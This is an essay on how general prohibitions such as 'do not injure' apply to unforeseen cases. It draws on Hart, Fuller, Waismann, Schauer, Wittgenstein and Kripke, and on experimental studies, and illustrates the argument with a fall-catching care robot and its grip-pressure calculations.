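# Open texture, rules versus standards, and applying "do not injure" to new cases

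## How a written prohibition meets a case its authors did not foresee

A prohibition is a general written instruction to many agents not to do a kind of thing on future occasions, such as "No dogs allowed" or "do not injure". Its authors have familiar cases in mind, but eventually someone has to apply their words to a case they did not foresee. Judges have long faced this problem, philosophers of language and law took it up in the twentieth century, and engineers now face it when they write prohibitions for machines that move among people. The question is whether the right application is determined by the words, the aim behind them, the habits of the people who use them, or a new decision.

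*Elderly Bodily Assistance Robot (E-BAR)* describes a robot that Bolli and Asada built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to catch older people living at home when they fall. MIT News compares it to a set of handlebars that follows the user from behind. When the user starts to fall, four airbags on its arms inflate and grip the pelvis within 250 milliseconds. The design requirements include "a strong grip", because old people often cannot stop a fall with their own muscles. But care professionals also warned the designers that old skin bruises easily.

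Bolli and Asada address the conflict between holding a person and not injuring them by calculating the pressure required. To hold a person of mass $m$ by friction alone, the airbags must satisfy $mg = 2AP\mu$, where $A$ is the contact area on each side of the body, $P$ the pressure and $\mu$ the coefficient of friction between clothes and skin. For an 80 kg person, 110 cm² of contact on each side and a coefficient of 0.51, the pressure is 0.07 megapascals (MPa). Skin typically bruises above 3.9 MPa, so they give a safety factor of 50. The real margin is probably smaller, since old skin bruises at a lower pressure and the equation treats the falling body as nearly still. Even so, the airbags seem able to hold the user without bruising them.

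Suppose a different robot has two hard pads that each touch only 2 cm² of the same person. The same equation gives a pressure of about 3.8 MPa, which is close to the pressure that bruises ordinary skin and very likely above the pressure that bruises an old patient's skin. The patient is falling, only this grip can catch them, and the robot's instructions include "do not injure". Does that instruction forbid the grip?

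Most people would want the robot to catch the patient, but it is harder to say why the sentence permits it. Perhaps a bruise is too slight to be an injury. Perhaps it is an injury, but rescue is an exception. Or perhaps the authors only wanted patients to end up less hurt, and the grip achieves that. All three explanations permit a grip that causes a bruise, but they lead to different conclusions if it breaks a rib.

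### Rules, standards and purposes

A rule is a command whose content somebody fixes before anyone acts, such as "do not exceed 50 km/h". A standard is a command whose content people work out case by case, when they act or when they judge the act afterwards, such as "drive with reasonable care". The difference is one of timing, as Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, draws it. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, brings it out with a police officer. An officer who must ticket everyone driving above fifty-five miles per hour has only to find out how fast the cars are going. An officer whose orders are to "ensure safe driving" has to decide what safe driving is. (Lawyers, Schauer among them, often say "rule" for any general instruction. "Prohibition" does that wider job here.)

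The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* points out that road law uses both rules and standards because bad driving is too varied for one measurable test. It also warns against treating a standard as a rule with an imprecise boundary. Someone who applies "careless driving" must decide what care drivers owe other people, and any line they draw follows from that decision.

The purpose of a prohibition is the aim it serves, as distinct from its wording. A prohibition is over-inclusive where it covers cases that its purpose does not require it to cover, and under-inclusive where it misses cases that its purpose does require it to cover. It is defeasible if it holds except in cases that nobody can fully list in advance.

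A safety specification is the set of written requirements for a machine's behaviour, whether they appear in a technical standard, program code or an AI model's instructions. A technical standard, despite its name, may consist largely of rules. E-BAR's requirements include both rules and standards. The requirement that the robot bear a vertical load of 800 newtons is a rule, and the requirement that it interact with the user "safely" is a standard.

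### Three kinds of doubt about a word

A word is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives "bat" as an example and contrasts it with "bald". "Bald" has one meaning but is vague, since nobody can say how many hairs make a man not bald. Vagueness is uncertainty about whether a word applies to borderline cases of a familiar kind.

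Open texture is the possibility that a general word, however well defined so far, meets a case for which its use has not been settled. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought it into legal theory. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) gives an exact definition, on which a predicate $P$ has open texture if there could be an object $a$ such that neither the established use of $P$ nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether $P$ holds of $a$. Its example, from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy, is "mother". For most of history, the woman who produced the ovum also carried the child, so the word raised no difficulty. Once medicine let different women do these things, existing usage did not settle which was the real mother.

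Vagueness and open texture also have different remedies. People can remove vagueness, or at least reduce it, by agreeing on a number. Shapiro and Roberts suggest calling a man tall if he is 1.835 metres or taller. Agreeing on a number can't remove open texture, because nobody knows in advance where the next gap will appear. Speakers can only deal with each case after it arises, by stretching the word, narrowing it or coining new terms, such as "gestational mother". Writers classify these problems differently. *Vagueness*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, treats vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity, and Shapiro and Roberts decline to say whether open texture is itself a kind of vagueness. A specification writer doesn't need to settle this, but does need to know which doubts a number will resolve.

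"Injure" is ambiguous because it can mean damaging a body or wronging a person, as in "the injured party". It is also vague, since it is unclear how faint a red mark can be and still count as an injury. And it has open texture. If a robot's grip disabled a device implanted under the skin but left every tissue intact, it would be unclear whether the robot had injured the person.

### What "do not injure" leaves unsettled

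The sentence "do not injure" leaves five questions open, and only one of them is what "injury" means. Bolli and Asada report "no bruising or other injuries" among their elderly users, so they count a bruise as an injury. This is useful because it lets a designer replace the word with a pressure limit, but it does not address pain that leaves no mark or the fright of someone whom a machine suddenly grabs by the hips.

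The prohibition clearly protects the patient, but it does not specify who else it protects. E-BAR's base has a mass of 110 kg, and a robot that lunges to catch a patient could roll over a nurse's foot. If the prohibition also covers the nurse, the robot may have no way to obey it toward both people, and the prohibition does not rank people or harms. It is also unclear whether the prohibition covers a technician with a hand inside the casing, or an intruder.

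Deciding what counts as causing an injury is harder still. In trials of the E-BAR robot's airbags, small leaks formed, the pressure stayed below its target, and the user slipped down onto the robot's arms. The user was not hurt, but if they had been, one observer might have said that the robot injured them and another that it failed to save them. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics explicitly covers harm through inaction. Reading inaction into a plain "do not injure" turns the prohibition into a duty to rescue, which then needs a limit. But if the rule excludes inaction, a robot that stands still while its patient falls has, oddly, obeyed it. A middle position would limit the duty to people who rely on the robot, such as a user who has put away a walking stick because the robot is behind them, and would not extend it to a passer-by.

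A prohibition on injury also has to deal with risk, because every movement near a frail person carries some chance of harm, and a robot that accepted no chance at all would never move. Hart discusses the same difficulty in human law in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argues that legislators can make a rule against killing because avoiding a killing almost always matters more than anything else at stake, and the exceptions are few and simple to state. They cannot do the same for carelessness, because precautions have to avert substantial harm without sacrificing too much else, and nobody can say beforehand what the sacrifice will be. Stopping to look and listen at a road is a trivial sacrifice unless the car is carrying a man who is bleeding to death. So the law requires reasonable care and leaves the balance to be struck in each case.

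"Do not injure" is worded like the rule against killing, but much of what it covers is better suited to a standard of reasonable care. This mismatch causes much of the difficulty in applying it. The same rule has to govern deliberately breaking someone's arm, which is close to Hart's case of killing, and taking a one-in-ten-thousand chance of bruising someone while helping them out of the bath, which is very different.

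A surgeon's incision is a wound on any reading of the word, but it is usually permissible with the patient's consent. Consent, surgery and rescue are the familiar exceptions to a rule against injury, but no list of exceptions looks complete. Hart did not think this was an objection to having rules: "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." In his example, a person may break a promise to visit a friend when someone else is dangerously ill, but the general duty to keep promises remains.

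Holton, in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, gives that open-ended "unless" a logical form. One rule supersedes another when its conditions include all of the other's and add something to them, and when the two verdicts conflict. "Killing in self-defence is not wrong" supersedes "killing is wrong" in this way. Holton then writes into every rule a further condition, "That's it", meaning that no true principle and set of facts supersede the argument at hand. Applied to the hard-padded robot, the argument runs:

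1. This grip injures the patient.
2. If an act injures someone, and That's it, do not do the act.
3. That's it.
4. So do not grip.

If a sound principle permits injuring a person slightly when nothing else will save them from a much worse injury, and the case fits that principle, then step 3 is false and the conclusion does not follow. Nobody had to list the exceptions in advance. The burden falls on whoever applies the prohibition, because step 3 is a claim of absence that covers every relevant fact and principle, including those the agent has overlooked. Holton remarks that many real moral arguments fail at this step.

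He also separates exceptions from doubts about what words mean. A promise can clearly be a promise and still not bind. Likewise, the bruise may clearly be an injury and the grip may still be right, so a better definition of "injury" would not supply the missing exception.

Theorists disagree about where exceptions to rules come from. *The Logic of Legal Requirements* (2012) attributes to Schauer the view that defeasibility depends on how a decision-making system chooses to treat its rules, and is not a property of the rules themselves. On this view, the institution around a care robot, rather than the wording of its rule, determines whether exceptions are allowed. Somebody has to decide whether the robot may make them itself or whether only the people who wrote its specification may.

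### Three ways to fail

A prohibition can go wrong in a new case through open wording, misfit or factual error. We use these three working categories to diagnose each later case, but do not claim that they are standard in the literature.

Wording is open when it leaves a case undecided. The English case of *Garner v Burr* (1951), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses at length, is an example. A statute made it an offence to use a "vehicle" without pneumatic tyres on a road. Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it behind a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because a chicken coop is not a vehicle. The appeal court reversed the decision, reasoning that the law existed partly to protect road surfaces and that iron wheels damage them. The court relied on the law's purpose, but the principle that nobody should be punished under a statute that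 does not clearly cover the act supported acquittal. If neither consideration was compelling, the law allowed either verdict until the appeal court chose.

In a misfit, the words of a prohibition do decide the case, but against its purpose. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog and permits a bear. Schauer adds that a prohibition that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may still fit badly in circumstances nobody could have imagined when writing it. Whether to correct a misfit is a separate question. On his account, a generalization that gives way whenever following it would not serve its purpose is only a rule of thumb. A real constraint holds even where it gives the wrong result, and people accept wrong results when they do not want whoever is applying the constraint to judge each case afresh.

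Schauer also observes that admitting the guide dog seems a smaller assertion of power than excluding the bear, though he doubts that this is always so. With a safety prohibition, making an exception seems the larger step, because a robot that removes items from its list of prohibited actions on its own judgement can hurt somebody, whereas one that adds items may become useless.

The remaining possibility is factual error, where the prohibition's words and purpose are both clear but the agent misjudges the situation. E-BAR's users trigger the airbags themselves with a joystick, and Bolli and Asada leave automatic fall detection for future work. A robot with automatic detection could see a man bend down for his slippers, conclude that he is falling, and clamp him. It could also assume that a leaking airbag is at full pressure and let him slide. Redrafting the prohibition would not prevent either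 error, though better sensors might.

We can tell the three problems apart by considering how competent people who knew all the facts would judge the case. If their knowledge alone would have prevented the mistake, the failure was factual. If they would still disagree about whether the word applies, the wording is open. If they would agree that it applies but that obeying the prohibition would defeat its purpose, there is a misfit between the rule and its purpose. One accident can involve more than one of these problems.

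The hard-padded robot that lets its patient fall could have failed in any of the three ways. If its makers count bruises as injuries and wrote no exception for rescue, the failure is a misfit, and they must either write the exception or accept the falls. If they never settled whether a bruise is an injury, the wording is open, and somebody has to decide whether it is. If the robot held back because it overestimated the pressure of its grip, it measured wrongly, and the prohibition can stay as it is.

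## "No vehicles in the park" and the open texture of general words

The makers of the hard-padded robot might try to settle in advance what "do not injure" covers by defining "injury" with a list of tissues, pressures and symptoms. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that no such definition could be complete. His paper, "Verifiability", attacked verificationism, the theory that the meaning of a statement is the method of verifying it, and was not about law. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, describes the theory as central to the Vienna Circle, the group of philosophers and scientists to which Waismann had belonged.

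Shapiro and Roberts quote his opening example, the statement "There is a cat next door". Suppose you go next door, see the cat, pat it and hear it purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or dies and comes back to life. You could say that it was never a cat and belongs to some new species, or that it is a cat with extraordinary properties. Past use of "cat" favours neither answer, because people have always assumed that cats do no such thing. So no set of observations conclusively verifies the statement.

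Waismann argues that people define a word by distinguishing its object from the things they might confuse with it. Chemists define gold in contrast to other metals and to alloys, which suffices for their needs. But such a definition always leaves some possibilities unaddressed, because nobody has had a reason to address them. If a substance passed every chemical test for gold but also gave off a new sort of radiation, chemists would have to decide whether it was gold. They could then add the radiation to the definition, but another discovery could raise the same problem. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, notes that Waismann applied this to material things such as chairs, because one can always learn more about them, but not to things such as geometrical figures. Waismann did not consider this openness a defect, because he thought a concept was good if it served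 the purpose for which people devised it.

This is also why he kept open texture apart from vagueness. People already use vague words like "heap" and "pink" inconsistently. They use "gold" consistently, but it still has open texture, which is only the possibility of vagueness. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, retells an example from J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher of the same period, in which a bird meets every known criterion for being a goldfinch and then explodes.

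Many philosophers would now say that "gold" was a bad example. On the view of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, a word like "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the familiar samples, so chemists would discover, rather than decide, whether the radiating substance was gold. Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject this view, but they point out that people classify things for many purposes besides science. For example, a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. Even if Kripke and Putnam are right about gold, I doubt that science could settle what counts as an injury. A physiologist can find out what a grip did to the small blood vessels under the skin, but whether that was an injury depends partly on why someone is asking, and a nurse, an insurer and a safety engineer ask for different reasons.

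### The toy car in the park

Hart introduced the example of a rule prohibiting vehicles in a park in a 1958 article and returned to it in *The Concept of Law* in 1961. According to Schauer, he aimed it at the legal realists, American lawyers who held that legal rules determine much less than they seem to. Hart thought the realists had paid too much attention to difficult appeals. An ordinary car falls in what Hart called the core of the rule, where its words plainly apply. Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars fall in the penumbra, where it is unclear whether the words apply. In Schauer's illustration, a driver with a family and a picnic in the pickup truck reads the sign and turns round, so the case never reaches court.

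In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart approaches the penumbra by comparing how two fathers teach a rule. One tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church. The other takes off his own hat and tells his son to watch. The second boy has to guess which details matter, such as whether he must use his left hand, move slowly, or put the hat under the seat. The first boy doesn't have to guess in familiar cases, because he has been given the rule in words. In an unfamiliar case, Hart argues, the words do little more than mark out the plain case as an example, and whoever applies them has to ask how far the new case resembles it. Rules of interpretation reduce the doubt but can't end it, because they too contain general words that need interpreting.

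Hart traces the doubt to two handicaps, ignorance of fact and the indeterminacy of aim that follows from it. If the world had a finite number of features, and legislators knew them all and every way they could combine, they could settle each case in advance. Suppose a child brings an electric toy car to the park. When the legislators banned vehicles, they decided that peace and quiet was worth the loss of cars, buses and motorcycles. They never considered whether it was also worth the loss of a child's pleasure, so searching their minds or their papers would not reveal an answer.

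Whoever wrote "do not injure" is in the same position. They have certainly decided that a patient's arm matters more than a quick transfer from bed to chair, but they may never have asked whether leaving a patient's hip unmarked matters more than preventing a fall.

On Hart's account, a judge decides whether the prohibition covers a toy car by asking whether the toy resembles the plain case "sufficiently" in "relevant" respects. Bix applies this test to roller skates, which make noise and endanger people as cars do, though much less, but are small and do not pollute the air. Counting similarities can't decide the case, because someone still has to judge which ones matter and how much. Hart says that relevance depends on the rest of the legal system and on the purpose people attribute to the prohibition. Even then, the judge must choose between letting children play with the toy car and keeping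 the park quiet. That choice need not be arbitrary. It makes the prohibition's aim more definite and, incidentally, settles what "vehicle" means in it.

A judge could avoid the choice by fixing the meaning of "vehicle" in advance, for instance as anything with wheels and a motor. Hart calls this attitude formalism. It makes the rule more predictable, but it means settling questions "in the dark". Under the wheels-and-motor definition, the rule would ban the toy car and also an electric wheelchair.

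Hart writes throughout about what "we" aim at and how "we" then choose. Bix observes that this describes a single body that both makes and applies the prohibition, which is unusual in law and hides much of the difficulty. It is unusual in robotics too. The people who write a robot's safety specification can revise their own aim when a surprising case comes up, but a robot that meets the case with nobody to consult would be revising someone else's aim.

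Hart took the term "open texture" from Waismann but used it for something more ordinary. Waismann was concerned with events that nobody can at present imagine, whereas Hart's legislators, as Bix says, were thinking about cars and could easily have thought of roller skates. Thornton argues that the two men describe different phenomena, and partly blames the translation. Waismann's German phrase was *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts, and the English term leaves out the word "concepts". Bix also denies that Hart derives judges' discretion from the nature of language. Hart admits that judges could freeze the meanings of words but objects that this would work badly. His objection is about how to run a legal system and doesn't depend on Waismann's account of open texture.

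The difference affects how much a drafter can achieve. With effort, a drafter can anticipate Hart's kind of surprise. One who spends a month in a nursing home will learn about thin skin, blood-thinning drugs and hip replacements, and can write about them. Bix imagines a drafter who has listed dozens of vehicle-like objects with clauses for each, and suggests that the remaining surprises would begin to look like Waismann's. Further listing would not remove those. A speaker faced with the gigantic cat can decline to call it anything, but Schauer stresses in *Friedrich Waismann and the Distinctive Logic of Legal Language* that a court must decide the case even when it does not know what to say. A robot with a patient falling in front of it must also do something, even if it only stands still.

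### Killing and careless injury

Hart thought that some prohibitions leave more room for choice than others. In his account, a rule can forbid killing because the fact that an act kills someone outweighs almost everything else about it, whereas carelessness needs a standard of reasonable care. The drawback is that people may breach such a standard before a court tells them what it required.

Which side does "do not injure" fall on? Hart's two examples, killing and carelessness, differ in two ways. Death is worse than most injuries, and killing, as he discusses it, is something a person does, whereas carelessness concerns the risks a person takes. The law applies a standard of care even to the risk of death. A motorist who drives sensibly accepts a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian on every trip without breaking the rule against killing.

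So severity alone can't make "do not injure" work as a rule. Hart's reasoning supports a rule against serious injuries that the robot knows it would cause, such as crushing a hand in its gripper, because few things outweigh that harm and a short list of exceptions might cover them. It does not support a rule against slight injuries, even certain ones, because many everyday considerations outweigh a bruise. It also does not support a rule against risking injury, whether slight or grave. Most of what a care robot does involves slight injuries or small risks, so only a small part of the prohibition can work as a rule, as the prohibition on killing does.

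Standards of care suit robots badly in one respect because a manufacturer can't ship ten thousand machines and wait for a court to explain what they should have done. Hart describes another technique that avoids this problem. A legislature can require an industry to provide "safe systems" of work but withhold penalties until an official body has studied the industry and specified what counts as safe.

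He adds that some features dominate only because people have agreed to let them. It does not matter which side of the road the law prescribes, but once it has chosen one, almost nothing justifies driving on the other. A specification can create rules like this. If everyone on a ward knows that the robot stops when someone presses the red button, there is seldom a good reason for it to keep moving. The exceptions, such as when a patient is already hanging from its arms, are easier to identify than the exceptions to "do not injure".

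### A truck on a pedestal

Lon Fuller, a professor at Harvard Law School, replied to Hart in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*. He accepted that some cases are doubtful but rejected the idea that words alone make the others plain. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Opponents who think it an eyesore appeal to the ban on vehicles. Fuller asked Hart whether the truck fell within the core or the penumbra.

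A working truck is plainly a vehicle, yet it seems absurd to say that the ban excludes one used as a memorial. Fuller concluded that we can never tell whether a prohibition applies without knowing what it is for. On this view, an ordinary car seems a plain case only because we see at once why anyone would keep cars out of a park.

By "purpose" Fuller meant, in Schauer's gloss, the purpose that a reasonable person would see a presumably reasonable law as serving, rather than whatever the drafters had in mind. But reasonable people can see more than one. Hart took the purpose of the ban to be peace and quiet. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, suggest the safety of the people in the park. Both purposes allow the truck memorial, but they give different answers for a fast, silent electric car, and the sign doesn't settle which purpose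 to apply. Appealing to purpose therefore settles the case of Fuller's truck but leaves some other cases as doubtful as before.

Schauer agrees with Fuller about the problem but thinks he was wrong about language. If words had meaning only on the particular occasion of their use, nobody could understand a sentence they had not heard before. We understand "the cat is on the mat" because English speakers share conventions about "cat", "mat" and "on" that hold across occasions. Fuller's own example also depends on such conventions. The truck is a striking case only because it is a vehicle, whatever the ban is for. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies instead, nobody would have thought of the ban.

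One can still quibble that a truck on a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, so Schauer prefers another of Fuller's examples. A station bans sleeping to deter people who might use it as a home, and a tired passenger nods off while waiting for a late train. Sleep is a physical state, so the passenger is clearly sleeping. An older case, from the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf, is closer to "do not injure". A law forbids drawing blood in the streets, and a surgeon performs an emergency operation in one. Arguing about the meaning of "blood" would not exempt the surgeon.

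Schauer uses such cases to separate two problems that Hart tended to conflate. Speakers don't know how to describe the exploding goldfinch, but everyone understands how the law applies to the surgeon's operation. The problem there is that the law's clear answer is a bad one, which the previous section called a misfit. Schauer suggests calling this legal open texture, to distinguish it from the linguistic sort. Whether a legal system has it depends on what its judges do with clear, bad answers. Sometimes they reject them, as the Supreme Court did in *United States v. Kirby* (1868) when it held that a statute against obstructing the mail did not apply to an officer who had arrested a mail carrier.

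Judges also sometimes accept them, and Schauer's case against Hart rests partly on this. Hart held that legal rules have exceptions that nobody can list in advance, and Schauer reads him as coming close to making this a necessary feature of rules. *On the Open Texture of Law* (Schauer, 2011) argues that it is only a contingent feature of certain rules in certain legal systems. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), for example, a statute required people to file papers "prior to December 31", and the Court enforced those words despite the argument that Congress had obviously meant to include the 31st. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), it enforced the Endangered Species Act to protect a three-inch fish, although the majority conceded that the cost to the public was great.

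These decisions are weaker evidence than they look, because a court that refused to excuse a late filing might have excused it if the filing office had burned down. But Schauer needs to show only that a rule without an "unless" is possible, and engineers build such rules. A circuit that cuts the power to a motor whenever a sensor registers more than a fixed force makes no exception for rescue or anything else. Its designers chose this, and they have to accept that the machine may some day drop a patient. I think this refutes the claim that rules are defeasible by nature.

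It is less clear that Hart needed the claim. He was answering sceptics who thought that a rule with unlisted exceptions was no rule at all, so he only had to show that a rule can have such exceptions. In 1983 he also gave ground to Fuller by accepting that a legal system could use a rule's purpose, or the intention behind it, to identify the rule's core cases, and so allow the truck into the park. The remaining difference was that Fuller believed a legal system must do this, while Hart accepted only that it may.

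### Aircraft and fair warning

Schauer thinks Hart almost certainly drew the park example from *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). A federal statute made it a crime to take a stolen motor vehicle across a state line, and McBoyle had done this with an aeroplane. The statute defined "motor vehicle" to include any "self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails", which arguably describes an aeroplane. Congress also had the same reason to stop people moving stolen aeroplanes as stolen cars. The Supreme Court nevertheless held that an aircraft was not a "motor vehicle" and reversed the conviction.

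Justice Holmes wrote in the opinion that in everyday speech "vehicle" makes people picture something that moves on land. He reasoned that a criminal statute should give people fair warning of what it forbids, in language they ordinarily understand. In his view, judges should therefore not extend the statute to aircraft just because the same policy seems to apply, or because Congress would probably have chosen broader words if it had thought of them. Aeroplanes were familiar when Congress passed the statute in 1919, so this was the mild kind of surprise Hart described. *Garner v Burr*, the chicken coop case, involved the same conflict between purpose and warning, and the English court decided it according to purpose.

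Even judges who could be trusted to improve on a rule's wording have a reason to keep to it, because people need fair warning of what the state may punish them for. A robot does not need this protection, so reading "injury" more broadly than its makers expected does not wrong it. Its manufacturer and operator do need it, because they may have to pay for a breach. The same prohibition may therefore deserve a broad reading when a robot uses it to choose a movement, and a narrow one when a court uses it to punish the manufacturer or operator.

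### What people do when text and purpose conflict

Hart and Fuller also differed, at least in emphasis, about how people apply prohibitions, and that can be tested. Struchiner and colleagues told 272 volunteers about a restaurant owner who banned dogs to protect customers from nuisance after one ran about and barked. Each volunteer judged four of eight cases. Of those who read about a quiet dog in a handbag, easily mistaken for a toy, 90% said its owner had broken the prohibition. Only 27% of those who read about a robot dog said the same, although volunteers rated it much more of a bother to customers (4.6 against 2.6 on a seven-point scale). For a guide dog, 48% said the prohibition had been broken.

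The next experiment covered four prohibitions: on shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping in a station and phones in class. The team varied separately whether somebody broke the rule's words and whether they defeated its purpose, then asked 200 volunteers whether the rule had been breached. The estimated chance that a volunteer would find a breach was 93% when a person did both and 4% when they did neither. It was 62% in over-inclusive cases, where someone broke only the words, for example by trying on brand-new shoes indoors without dirtying the floor. It fell to 22% in under-inclusive cases, where someone defeated only the purpose, for example by walking in barefoot from the mud. Volunteers with legal training gave similar answers (58% and 25%).

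This favours Hart, since Fuller's view predicts the opposite order. But the comparison is not quite even. Volunteers' ratings of whether the words had been broken rose by 3.6 points out of seven when the words were broken, while their ratings of whether the purpose had been defeated rose by only 1.6 when it was defeated. The purposes may have suffered less damage than the words did, and Struchiner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for seriousness. The pattern also failed for the rule about vehicles in the park, where the test case was a toy car and most volunteers seem to have thought that it was not a car.

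The volunteers said whether someone had broken a prohibition, not whether that person had acted wrongly. A person could say without contradiction that the hard-padded robot broke "do not injure" but was right to grip.

Purpose mattered more in a third experiment, for which the team wrote 24 borderline cases. In some the doubt was about the words, as when a law forbids sending text messages while driving and a driver dictates a message to his phone and causes a crash. In others it was about the purpose, as when an agnostic sits in a chapel that exists to protect religious minorities and reads the biography of an atheist mathematician. Each of 175 people judged four cases and answered only one question about them: whether the person broke the rule, did what its text describes, or was to blame. Across the cases, judgements that the rule had been broken correlated about equally with judgements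 about the text (0.55) and about blame (0.61). Hart could accept this, since he expected people to look beyond the words when a case falls in the penumbra.

Asking each person a single question may also have affected the results, however, because the earlier volunteers had text and purpose set out in front of them. In a fourth study, which examined this possibility, Struchiner and colleagues report that blame affected people's spontaneous judgements, but that the effect disappeared when the conditions encouraged them to analyse the case. The same person may read a prohibition in Fuller's way at first and in Hart's way on reflection.

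Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, investigated the question in 15 countries, with 5,794 participants across their studies. People mostly followed the letter of a rule over its spirit, but how strongly they did so varied a good deal between countries, because moral judgements of the act influenced people more in some than in others. Legal experts set those judgements aside more readily than laypeople did. When pairs of people played a game that rewarded them for giving the same interpretation but did not let them talk to each other, they kept more closely to the literal meaning.

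Hannikainen and colleagues explain this by saying that people who disagree about what is right can still coordinate on the literal meaning. A patient, a nurse and a programmer who have never met are rather like those players. Each can guess how the others would read "do not injure" more easily than what they would consider a fair price for a rescue. But they can coordinate on the literal meaning only where it is clear, and they could all read the words literally and still disagree about the bruise.

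## Wittgenstein's pupil and whether a rule fixes its own application

Strangers can coordinate on the literal meaning of a prohibition where that meaning is clear, but this doesn't explain what makes it clear. One natural answer is that understanding a rule is enough to know what it requires in cases one has never considered. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein tested that answer on an order that seems to leave no room for doubt.

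Wittgenstein imagines a teacher who has taught a pupil to write out number series on orders of the form "+n" and tested him up to 1000. She then asks him to continue the "+2" series past 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When she objects, he is puzzled and says that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because he agrees with all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that the pupil naturally understands the order as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000". He compares the pupil to someone who reacts to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

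The teacher will probably reply that she meant him to write 1002 after 1000. But she may not have thought of that step when she gave the order, and she certainly didn't think of every later one, such as 100036 after 100034. If she says she meant him to write the next number but one each time, he can apply that sentence oddly too. Wittgenstein doesn't doubt that she would have answered "1002" if anyone had asked her. He compares this to saying that she would have jumped in if somebody had fallen into the water. That may well be true, but it doesn't mean she had already thought of every step.

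### Interpretation and training

Wittgenstein reserves the word "interpretation" for substituting one expression of a rule for another. If people always needed an interpretation to know what "+2" requires, they would need a second to know what the first requires, and so on endlessly. Since some interpretation will reconcile any action with the rule, the pupil's 1004 would be as correct as 1002. The paradox of section 201 is that a rule can't determine any action, because every action accords with it on some interpretation. Every action also conflicts with it on some other interpretation, so there is neither accord nor conflict.

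Wittgenstein answers the paradox in the same section. It rests on the mistaken assumption that grasping a rule always means interpreting it. There must also be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and people show it when they obey the rule or go against it in actual cases. A walker normally follows a signpost by reacting as she was trained to, without choosing between interpretations of it. Training alone would explain only what causes her to turn left, so Wittgenstein adds that she goes by the signpost only because there is a custom of using signposts regularly. Within a custom, thinking that one is obeying a rule is different from obeying it.

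The training consists of examples, imitation, encouragement and correction. If the pupil keeps asking why he should go on like that, the teacher eventually runs out of reasons and can only say that this is what she does. People with the same training nearly always go on in the same way, which is why arithmetic works and mathematicians do not fight over whether somebody has followed a rule.

Communication requires agreement in judgements as well as in definitions. Wittgenstein's example is measurement. Describing a method of measuring is different from stating a result, but what people call "measuring" depends partly on the results staying fairly constant. A limit on a robot's grip, stated in newtons, would not restrict the grip if competent technicians regularly got wildly different readings from the same gripper.

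Wittgenstein says that people agree in the language they use, and that what they then say in it is true or false. Majority opinion doesn't decide which it is, so all the nurses on a ward can be wrong that a patient has no fracture. But if nobody had a settled way of telling fractures from other conditions, the nurses' claim could be neither right nor wrong.

### Kripke's sceptic

The philosopher Saul Kripke turned the paradox into a more systematic argument in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. He presented it as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, but most Wittgenstein scholars reject it as a reading of Wittgenstein. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out the argument step by step.

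Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic now suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If so, you should have answered 5. Every sum you have done fits both functions. The sceptic admits that the suggestion is wild, accepts that your memory is perfect, and agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. The only issue is whether you meant the sum by "plus". If you did, some fact about you must make that true, and the same fact must show why you are justified in answering 125 now.

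You might say you learned a method for adding two numbers, which is to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" you meant "quount", which gives the usual results only for the heaps you have met so far. Explaining one rule by another restarts the regress, because the second rule is open to the same doubt.

A more promising answer is that you mean plus because you are disposed to answer with the sum. Kripke objects that dispositions, like past answers, are finite. Some numbers are too long for you to take in before you die, so your dispositions also fit a function that differs from addition only for those numbers. Asking what you would say with a much bigger brain doesn't help, because nobody knows what such a brain would do.

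People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. She seems to be adding badly, but if her dispositions determine what she means, she is computing some other function perfectly. Kripke thought nearly all the objections came down to a further one, that the meaning of "plus" concerns what you ought to say rather than what you are disposed to say.

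### Building the rule into a machine

Kripke argued that building the rule into a machine does not avoid this problem, even though a machine can add without meaning anything. "The machine" could refer either to its program or to the physical object. If it refers to the program, the sceptic can give a deviant reading to the program's instructions as easily as to the word "plus". The physical object takes only a finite range of inputs, so its behaviour fits many functions that differ outside that range.

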